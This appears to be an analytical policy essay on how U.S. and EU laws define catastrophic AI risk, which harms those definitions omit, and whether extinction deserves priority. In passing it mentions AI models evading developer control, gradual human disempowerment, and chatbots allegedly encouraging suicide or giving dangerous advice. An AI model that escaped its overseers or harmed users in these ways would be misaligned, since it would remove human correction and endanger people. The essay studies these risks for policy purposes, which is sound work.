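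Cimino compared the proposed power to how courts handle urgent workplace risks. Under the federal workplace safety law, the Labor Secretary can ask a court to stop a practice that could be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before normal enforcement could remove the danger. The comparison helps the critics because the law sets no minimum number of victims, so danger to one worker in an unsafe trench is enough. Mowshowitz notes that a court can issue a temporary order under this law without first notifying the employer, and thinks mistakes with frontier AI may be much harder to undo than ordinary industrial accidents.

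A threshold of one death would probably not work for a general-purpose AI model. Closing a trench affects one building site, but hundreds of millions of people may use the same model, so it is likely to contribute to some deaths each year, as cars and painkillers do. Officials could then justify suspending almost any model they disliked. A power to block therefore needs either a minimum size of harm or a way to weigh the harm against the benefits, and the critics have not shown that 50 deaths is clearly the wrong minimum.

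Drafters can make a lower minimum for harm more reasonable by allowing smaller interventions. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access instead of shutting down the whole model. Blocking unverified users from getting a model's help with virology is far less disruptive than shutting the model down, so it could be justified to prevent a much smaller harm. But the bill sets the same minimum for both interventions.

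The word "imminent" may matter more than either number. Suppose a company is days away from publishing the weights of a model that could help people make a biological weapon. The first attack might be years away, and by then nobody could recall the weights. If a court required the attack itself to be imminent, the government would lose its only chance to act, even if it expected a million deaths. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This seems to cover the case, because the *risk* becomes present as soon as people can download the model.

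The burden of proof also differs between the bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a court before anything stopped. Two bills with identical figures for deaths and dollars could therefore lead to opposite results for the same model on the same evidence. Lowering the figure in Anthropic's draft from 50 people to 10 would probably change less than letting the government act first and prove its case afterwards.

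By contrast, one clause in the June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 set no minimum number of victims. It let the attorney general ask a court to shut down a model if its developer had broken the law and the model had done harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A drafter could use a similar clause to avoid choosing a number of deaths, but a judge would then have to decide how large a risk to public safety justifies a shutdown.

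## Which harms do the definitions leave out, and why?

The American definitions of catastrophic risk set thresholds for deaths and dollar losses, but they also limit how the harm happens, what causes it and who is responsible. A harm can therefore far exceed the thresholds and still fall outside the definitions. Much of what they leave out is diffuse harm, which affects many people or builds up over a long time without any single large event. They also leave out most structural harm, which comes from how AI changes institutions, markets or the balance of power, with no single culprit.

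### One incident at a time

California's law and the FRONTIER Act count deaths, injuries and damage only if they arise from "a single incident". OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose a chatbot with that many users contributes to one death a year for every million of them, perhaps by encouraging a suicidal person or giving bad advice about a medicine. The rate is invented to show the arithmetic:

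1,200,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,200 deaths a year

That is 24 times the figure of 50, every year. But the deaths happen one at a time in different homes, so no single incident comes close to 50. A developer could honestly assess catastrophic risk under either text without mentioning these deaths.

California's legislators had considered wider wording. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of SB 53 that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a model, acting largely on its own, defrauded 100,000 pensioners of $15,000 each over two years, the $1.5 billion total might have counted as one scheme under that version. Under the final wording, each theft is probably a separate incident. Even the earlier wording might not have covered the 1,200 deaths, since selling a chatbot with a rare and dangerous fault is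 not obviously a scheme.

Florida sued OpenAI over alleged harms of this kind in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, while the company presented it as safe, especially for children. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The alleged injuries involve individual people in separate conversations, so they are not added together under a single-incident definition.

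### A closed list of causes

Under the definition in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the model must also have done one of three things:

- It gave help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
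- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

California's list is nearly the same. Harm from any other cause does not count, even if one incident kills thousands.

The list includes murder but not manslaughter. Suppose a model that manages medicines for a chain of hospitals misreads a unit and gives 60 patients a fatal dose in one night. A careless pharmacist who did this might be charged with manslaughter, but murder generally requires intent or something close to it. The model also did not help with a weapon or escape control, so the risk of such an incident is probably not a catastrophic risk under either text, even though more than 50 people died in a single incident.

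Small differences in wording also affect which harms are covered. The federal bill covers help with cyber weapons, but California's list of weapons, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises it, includes only the other four kinds. If a criminal gang closely supervised a model while it wrote software to shut down a region's hospitals, the federal definition might apply. California's probably would not, because it covers cyberattacks only when no human meaningfully oversees them.

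SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's clause for other harms of comparable severity, so its list of harms is closed. With a closed list, companies and inspectors know what to test for, and officials can't stretch the law as far. But lawmakers have to guess how a new technology will go wrong.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

Both definitions exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. If an American agency lawfully used a model to disable an enemy's power grid and 100 hospital patients died, the exemption would apply, but it would not apply if a foreign government used the same model in the same way.

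California had a constitutional reason for this exemption, because a state has very little power to regulate the federal government. The committee's analysis also lists the exemption among the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". The EU's AI Act likewise excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which the EU's treaties leave largely to its member countries. But Congress regularly regulates federal agencies, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act need a different reason. Representative Trahan's office mentions the exemption in its summary but doesn't give one.

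A sponsor could say that agencies already answer to Congress and the courts, and that a company should not have to second-guess a lawful order. This is a good reason not to punish the company for what an agency does, but a weaker reason to leave the danger out of the company's risk assessment, since the agency and its overseers might want to know about it. Requiring orders to be lawful also gives less protection than it seems to, because governments can change the law. People who worry that AI will concentrate power in the state often have in mind steps that would each be legal.

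### How discrimination left Europe's mandatory list

European drafters started with a wider view of which risks matter, then narrowed it. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the EU's code of practice, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part in preparing it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, listed five risks that every company signing the code would have to assess: weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The last could arise if many organisations used a biased model to make important decisions about people.

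Discrimination already fit the drafters' criteria less well than the other risks did. The drafters explained that in choosing risks they had considered whether a harm could happen fast, set off further harms, be hard to reverse or let a few people do great damage. An epidemic fits these criteria much better than a pattern of unfair loan refusals, even if the refusals affect millions of people.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". A company would have to consider it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters emphasised that they considered the demoted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act, and EU laws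 on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt with them better.

Later that month, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter to the Commission. As Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) explain in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, the lawmakers argued that a model can pose a systemic risk simply because very many people use it. Caroli had helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer. The three add that discrimination by AI is already happening, and they see the change as a sign of corporate pressure. They report that a participant at a workshop on the code spoke of the need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

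The most detailed reply to the drafters is CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Centre for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for finished products do not cover every product built on a powerful model, and a company that builds such a product may be unable to fix a bias in the model underneath.
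- The platform law's duty to assess risks applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The digital markets law has no provisions specifically about fundamental rights.

CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter whose signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, objected that outside assessors would examine only the risks that the developer chose to identify.

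The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, appeared in July 2025. It specifies four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter lists examples to help them. These include discrimination and two that were not among the third draft's examples, public mental health and the concentration of power.

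Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, welcomed the final version because they thought it no longer distinguished between systemic risks. This seems too generous. Companies must always assess the four specified risks, as CSET points out, but they decide for themselves whether any others qualify. A risk still has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. In the example of the 1,200 deaths, a company in Europe would at least have to consider mental health. It could then conclude that an older, weaker chatbot can encourage a suicidal person just as well, and that the risk therefore does not come from the new model's advanced abilities.

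### Catastrophes without a single event

Critics of the European code mostly argued that discrimination is serious enough to be on the list. Some researchers go further and argue that slow or structural harm can be as catastrophic as a pandemic.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that people usually divide AI dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so they can miss how a technology changes the situation in which everybody acts. Suppose better AI lets two nuclear powers find each other's hidden missiles. Neither country has misused anything and every system works as designed, but in a crisis each has more reason to strike first. A war that began this way could kill millions in a day, so it might well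 count as a single incident. It would probably still fall outside the closed list, because no model helped to make or release a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. People usually imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative path, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. If that shock is a cyberattack, an investigator who looks only at the attack will blame it for the whole collapse, although the earlier damage made recovery impossible.

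*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to harm that might not involve a sudden shock. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have had to take some account of what ordinary people want. If AI does most of the work and fighting, they will have less reason to. States that rely on oil revenue are a rough precedent, since they are often less accountable to their citizens than states that rely on taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues think that changes in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another until people permanently lose the ability to influence their own future.

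The phrase "loss of control" in the standards does not cover the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the European code, it means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the scenario, every model might obey its owner perfectly. An owner could shut a model down at any time but would then lose out to competitors who kept theirs running.

There are good objections to all three accounts. Each depends on a long chain of social changes that nobody can forecast with much confidence. Slow harms also leave time to respond, as governments did with child labour and leaded petrol, and people might use AI to defend their interests. And with enough steps, almost any social change can be called a route to catastrophe, just as almost any conduct could be called harmful in the disputes over Mill's principle. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that extra time helps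 only if people still have the power to act, and they expect people to lose that power. The three accounts make a much stronger case that a slow catastrophe is possible than that one is likely. But if one is possible, a definition that requires a sudden event leaves out some of the worst outcomes as well as minor ones.

### Administrative reasons and rankings of harm

Drafters leave out diffuse and structural harms for four main reasons: causation is unclear, other laws cover them, enforcement would be unworkable, and a new law should focus on unprecedented dangers. The reason for leaving out a harm is administrative if the drafters would include it once the practical difficulty was gone. Otherwise, they are ranking one harm above another.

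**Unclear causation** is partly an administrative problem. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so a group of 1.2 billion people would have roughly 108,000 suicides a year even without a chatbot. If all 1,200 deaths in the invented example were additional suicides, they would raise that total by about 1%, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics. A court would also struggle to determine whether a particular person would have died anyway.

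But companies can observe some warning signs of suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It could check whether a new model responds to such conversations better or worse than the old one. The evidence about AI-assisted pandemics is also poor, since none has happened, yet lawmakers regulate that risk. Someone who accepts a rough forecast for a biological attack but demands proof for suicides is ranking the harms, unless they can explain why the attack deserves more precaution. The number of people who could die in one attack may justify more precaution, but that is a value judgment and not a problem with the evidence.

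**Coverage by other laws** is an administrative reason for leaving out a harm as long as those laws actually cover it. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws and state laws that protect minors. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states are considering separate bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. CDT's list of gaps weakens this reason for leaving out discrimination in Europe, because it identifies cases where other laws would not apply. The reason is weaker still for structural harm. No statute makes anyone responsible for noticing that citizens are losing influence over their government because it no longer needs their labour.

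The need for **workable enforcement** is a strong reason to limit the power to shut a model down, since any widely used chatbot probably contributes to some deaths. It is a much weaker reason to limit reporting. Drug regulators, for example, look for patterns in reports of side effects from individual patients. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, which had struck patients one at a time.

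The FRONTIER Act already partly separates reporting from shutdown. As *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes, three of its four triggers for an incident report require no harm, while the emergency powers depend on catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could similarly ask developers for a yearly estimate of diffuse harm without letting anyone suspend a model because of it. That would work for suicides or medical errors, but less well for gradual disempowerment, because one company's report could reveal little about the combined effect of what all companies and governments do. Competition law, tax policy or constitutional reform might be better tools, and a drafter who leaves the problem to them is not treating it as less important, as long as somebody takes it up.

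**A focus on unprecedented harms** is the reason that most clearly involves ranking harms. Some of its defenders may mean only that a new law does the most good where no older law exists, which repeats the argument about coverage. Others think a new kind of mass killing deserves attention ahead of familiar harms that kill as many people. They may be right, especially if the new kind could grow without limit while the familiar ones stay at a steady level. But a family that has lost someone to a chatbot's bad medical advice could reasonably ask why a danger's novelty should matter more than the number of people it kills.

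## Should preventing extinction come before preventing disasters humanity would survive?

The harms that the American definitions do cover range from an attack with 51 casualties to the death of everyone on Earth. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating extinction as a special case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think that the gap between peace and the first war is larger, but he thought that the gap between the two wars is "very much greater".

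In deaths, the second gap is much smaller than the first, at 1% of the population against 99%, but Parfit thought it greater because he was also considering the people who would come later. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 1% of today's population survived a war, 80 million people could start again, and in time the war might be a terrible episode early in a long history. That would make it a recoverable catastrophe, meaning a disaster after which humanity can rebuild, whereas the second war would leave no one to rebuild.

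### Two policies

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Policy B cuts by 1 in 100 the chance of a disaster that would kill 20 million people. Which policy saves more lives depends on who counts:

| People counted | Expected lives saved by A | Expected lives saved by B |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion now alive | 80,000 | 200,000 |
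| Those 8 billion and a trillion future people | About 10 million | 200,000 |

B's figure stays the same in the second row because humanity would recover from the smaller disaster and the later generations would still be born.

A trillion future people is not an unreasonable assumption, since at today's rate of about 130 million births a year it would take less than 8,000 years to reach. A would also win with far fewer, because the two policies tie at 12 billion future people, which is less than a century of births. If there will be a trillion, A wins even if each of them counts for only 2% as much as a person alive today. So a small concern for future people is enough to reverse the answer, provided it extends to people who will never exist if the policy fails.

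### Do people who might never exist count?

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in every life it contains, so a happy life in the year 3000 adds as much as an equally happy life now. Because extinction would prevent all future human lives, this view favours A.

Person-affecting views say that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. According to *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, many people are attracted to these views by the thought that one outcome can be better or worse for a person than another only if the person exists in both. If humanity dies out in 2100, a girl who would have been born in 2300 loses nothing, because she never exists. On this view, extinction is still dreadful because it kills 8 billion people, but it is not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly all of them, so the view favours B.

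Parfit's main objection to person-affecting views concerns choices that change who is born. Imagine that a government picks a cheap way to store nuclear waste, and in 300 years a leak kills thousands of people. The choice also slightly changes where people work and whom they meet, so after 300 years the victims are people who would not have existed under the safer option. If their lives were worth living, the cheap option was not worse for them. In a later talk, Parfit called it clearly false that such a choice could not be wrong. (In the book he remarked that officials who decide about nuclear energy had better not hear of the problem.)

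This is a strong objection to the simplest person-affecting views, but it doesn't show that extinction is uniquely bad. Someone can think it very wrong to poison people living in 2300 without thinking that there ought to be people in 2300.

The total view has its own problem, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If every life worth living adds value, then some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people who all live extremely well. Averaging wellbeing instead of adding it up avoids this conclusion but has a stranger implication. Parfit imagined a disease that sterilises nearly everyone outside France. If the French would have been the happiest nation anyway, the disappearance of all other nations raises the average and so counts as an improvement. Parfit searched for a theory without such results and admitted that he had not found one.

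But people can reach Parfit's conclusion about the two wars without accepting the total view. He pointed out that those who see little value in a sum of happiness could agree with him if they care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements are probably still to come. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord adds that the living owe something to the generations who built what they inherited. Both reasons make extinction worse than its death toll alone would make it, but neither establishes how much worse, so they can't settle a choice between A and B by arithmetic.

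### Very large numbers

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future, use arithmetic to argue for putting extinction first. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. At a hundred years per life, that makes 10^16 lives. Cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. He concluded that reducing this risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, although he offered this as a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral ends.

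Bostrom openly assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. The last two assumptions make up most of the total view, so a reader who rejects them has no reason to accept his figure.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) goes further and treats the harm of total destruction as infinite, because it lasts forever. No finite benefit could then justify any chance of it. Taken literally, this gives governments very little guidance. A one in ten chance of an infinite loss and a one in a trillion chance are both infinitely bad, and almost any policy, including inaction, carries some tiny chance of total destruction.

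### How long is the future likely to be?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and questions the size of the future instead. If humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, and each century is worth v, then *High risk, low reward* values the future at

v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, the future is worth four centuries, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1%. People who think extinction is very likely therefore have less to gain by preventing it now, because something else will probably cause it soon afterwards. In this model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth only as much as halving it from 2% to 1%.

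Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a similar point about Bostrom's calculation. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity must keep its risk below about two in a million in every century. Nobody alive today can do much about the risk in the year 500,000, so even a seemingly tiny reduction in the total risk would require millions of generations to keep their own risk very low.

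Many longtermists answer that the present is a "time of perils". On this hypothesis, risk is high now because people have acquired dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, and it will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for this. The dispute matters a great deal for policy A. If 13 billion people are born in each century that humanity survives, A compares with B's 200,000 as follows:

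| Risk of extinction after this century | Expected future people | Expected lives saved by A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% per century forever | 52 billion | 600,000 |
| 1% chance that it falls to 0.1%, otherwise 20% | About 180 billion | 1.9 million |
| Certain to fall to 0.1% | 13 trillion | 130 million |

A comes out ahead in every row, but only by a factor of three in the first, where it would fall behind if B's disaster killed 80 million people instead of 20 million. Under Thorstad's argument, people who hold the total view can still treat extinction as a serious priority, but they lose the reason for putting it ahead of nearly everything else.

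The middle row illustrates a reply from *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that lasting safety will never come, because even a small chance of it keeps the expected number of future people very large. *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to call survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. The reply's arithmetic is sound, but nearly three quarters of the expected future people in the middle row depend on a possibility with a 1% chance of being true, and some careful people are unwilling to let remote possibilities guide public policy.

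*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a result much like Thorstad's through a different argument, based on an economic model. In the model, people who expect extinction become more impatient and invest less in the long term, so their incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the danger grows. The paper treats this as a trap and recommends binding international agreements to escape it. Thorstad would say that some of this weakening is justified.

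### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Other critics focus more on who chose what to count than on the numbers. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that research on existential risk was not yet fit for purpose, partly because it did not make room for a range of values. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast amounts of value, and measures value by utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist standards (transhumanists hope that technology will take people beyond their present biology). Cremer and Kemp think that most people do not share these values, and that the approach suits elites who themselves add to the danger.

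Bostrom's definitions give this complaint some support. One of his four kinds of existential catastrophe is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the highest feasible levels of economic productivity and control over nature. Ten billion people living in peace for a million years with technology slightly better than today's would fall into this category, though many people would call that a triumph. The complaint has less force against a concern with extinction alone, because almost everyone would object to extinction without holding any special philosophy. An unpopular view can be true, but a government that imposes one on everybody needs a better reason than its advocates' conviction.

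Bostrom also defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which need not be human. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay that commenters attribute to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, objects that a total utilitarian, who has no preference for any species, could then favor giving AI systems almost everything. Doing so would maximize total happiness if the systems turned out to be conscious and could get more happiness than people from the same energy. The essay notes that Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. If people died out and blissful machines inherited the galaxy, that would be a disaster for humans but hardly one for intelligent life from Earth.

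The essay calls utilitarians at AI companies an insider threat, but its evidence is thin. It relies on friendships, marriages and careers that link the companies to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. It also cites one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with morally superior machines replacing humanity. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. A utilitarian also has a strong reason to keep AI under human control, since a system that escaped might pursue a pointless goal and feel nothing.

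Even if these doubts are right, the theory that most firmly puts extinction first does not forbid every path to human extinction. The essay's preferred view is that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. That view would rule out handing the world to machines, but it would probably also weaken the case for policy A, because people in the year 5000 are not closely connected to anybody now alive.

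### Present lives may be enough

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, try to make the dispute less important. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and propose that the US spend about $400 billion over a decade on measures such as vaccines, pathogen detection, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume this would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point, and so save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at $7 million per statistical life, the lowest value the US transport department then used, and with a steep discount for the delay, the benefit comes to $646 billion. About four fifths of it would go to Americans who are already alive.

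The weak part of the argument is the assumption that the package would reduce risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which Shulman and Thornley support by saying that it seems a low bar. If the true reduction were half as large, the package would fail their most cautious test, but it would still pass the one they consider more realistic, under which benefits exceed costs more than twentyfold. Still, the argument needs no premise about unborn people. Shulman and Thornley think this is essential in a democracy, because a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have reason to demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

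Shulman and Thornley's argument supports much more prevention, but it doesn't put preventing extinction first. By this method, a disaster that kills 5 billion of the 8 billion people now alive is five eighths as bad as extinction, and policy B still beats policy A. They add that longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. They think governments should then buy as much of this as citizens are willing to fund.

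### How lay people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people would say about his three outcomes. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which of the two gaps between them was greater. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

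In the main study, 1,251 British participants each saw one of five versions. Two of these replaced the victims with zebras or had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. A fourth version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fifth told them that this future would be better than today "in every conceivable way". Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 855 Americans, and repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who thought the second gap greater, and so found extinction uniquely bad:

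| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's guess held for the general public but not for people who share his concern. Schubert and colleagues infer that most participants focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long term. The zebra version fits this explanation, since people probably grieve less for individual zebras and so think more about the species. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

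After the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first gap greater, so a lack of thought may not fully explain the public's view. The version with the wonderful future draws attention to the long term, but it also guarantees a paradise that nobody can promise. The percentages also exclude participants who gave a different ranking at the start. They made up 17% of the British group that saw no prompt and about a third of the equivalent group of students.

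In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked related questions in the United States and China, but did not repeat the comparison of gaps. About 69% of the first American sample and 70% of the Chinese sample said that extinction within a century would be bad. The median American participant put its chance at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. The median American participant said the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to be society's top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

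The answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When the question mentioned no other issues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value, the method behind the comparison of A and B, but it didn't change how highly they ranked extinction risk. Either people have other reasons for their priorities, or the lesson was too short to change them.

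### What the standards assume

California's law and the FRONTIER Act put an attack that kills 51 people in the same category as human extinction. A developer that wanted only to minimise its chance of contributing to a catastrophe, as the two measures define it, would choose policy B over policy A, because B reduces that chance a thousand times as much. It would still choose B if the disaster B helps prevent would kill 60 people instead of 20 million, even though B would then save less than one life in expectation and A would save at least 80,000. Neither the total view nor any person-affecting view supports choosing B in that case.

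A single threshold is a reasonable way to decide which risks a company must report on, but it is a poor guide to priorities because it leaves developers to rank the risks above it themselves. A limit that gets disproportionately stricter as the number of deaths rises, like the one Dutch regulators have used for chemical plants, would help rank disasters of different sizes. But it counts only deaths, so it leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

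The FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk comes closer to the philosophical question, because the size of the harm affects the result. An auditor who believed that a model carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction could enter an expected loss of 80,000 lives by counting only people alive today, or about 10 million by also counting a trillion people who might otherwise be born. Two auditors who agreed about every fact could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagreed about whether to count future people.

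Some official texts single out extinction or the loss of human control. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, but has officials assess it together with other global catastrophes. China's latest framework singles out risks to human survival, and the European code and the FRONTIER Act single out loss of control.

Giving loss of control this extra attention does not require the total view. A regulator might want early reports because a model that escapes its developer could cause ordinary harm. People alive today would also suffer if they permanently lost the power to correct their mistakes, whether suddenly or through gradual disempowerment. But these reasons justify only as much priority as the interests of living people support. If a company spent most of its safety budget on preventing a very unlikely extinction,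 and so guarded less well against a likelier attack on a city, it would need to say that it was counting future generations, and roughly how many.

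## How much benefit may be given up to avoid a catastrophe?

A company can reduce the risk from a model by delaying it, restricting it or never building it. Each of these gives up some or all of the model's benefits, including saved lives if the model would have helped to cure a disease. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company has mitigated catastrophic risk enough when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk that remains.

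### Whose benefits, and who estimates them?

The bill defines catastrophic risk in detail, with figures for casualties and damage and a list of causes, but none of its 22 definitions covers benefits. A benefit could be a new cancer drug, a cheaper call centre or the developer's own profit. The text leaves open whether benefits to people outside the United States count, and over what period. American agencies have long used discount rates of 3% and 7% a year for future benefits. At 3%, a treatment that arrives in 20 years counts 55% as much as one that arrives today, and at 7%, 26% as much.

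The comparison also uses different baselines for risks and benefits. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes help that is already publicly available, presumably because an attacker could get it anyway. Benefits have no matching exclusion, so an auditor could credit a model with a discovery that scientists would have made a month later without it.

Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would do the estimating. The Office of Representative Trahan describes the benefit test as the benchmark for their assessments. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire one. Applicants for a licence propose their own metrics and methods, and a Commerce official must find every part of the plan adequate. That official could insist on a common way of counting benefits, but the bill doesn't require one. Developers choose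 which licensed organisation to hire, and they have a reason to prefer one that gives high estimates of benefits.

The test also allows more useful models to pose more risk. Read literally, the definition is met if benefits exceed risk by any amount. Unlike Britain's ALARP duty, it would not require a cheap safeguard that halved the remaining risk.

### Growth against extinction

Economists have tried to work out how much risk very large benefits could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up" and uses it only to show how the trade-off works.

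Society has to decide when to stop. One more year brings growth of g. It also brings a chance δ of losing everything, and the size of that loss depends on v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

which is the same as v < g/δ. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should start. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should stop when it reaches 10.

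How soon that happens depends on γ, a parameter that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
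| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start, whatever γ is. When γ is 1, doubling the estimated risk therefore changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to never starting.

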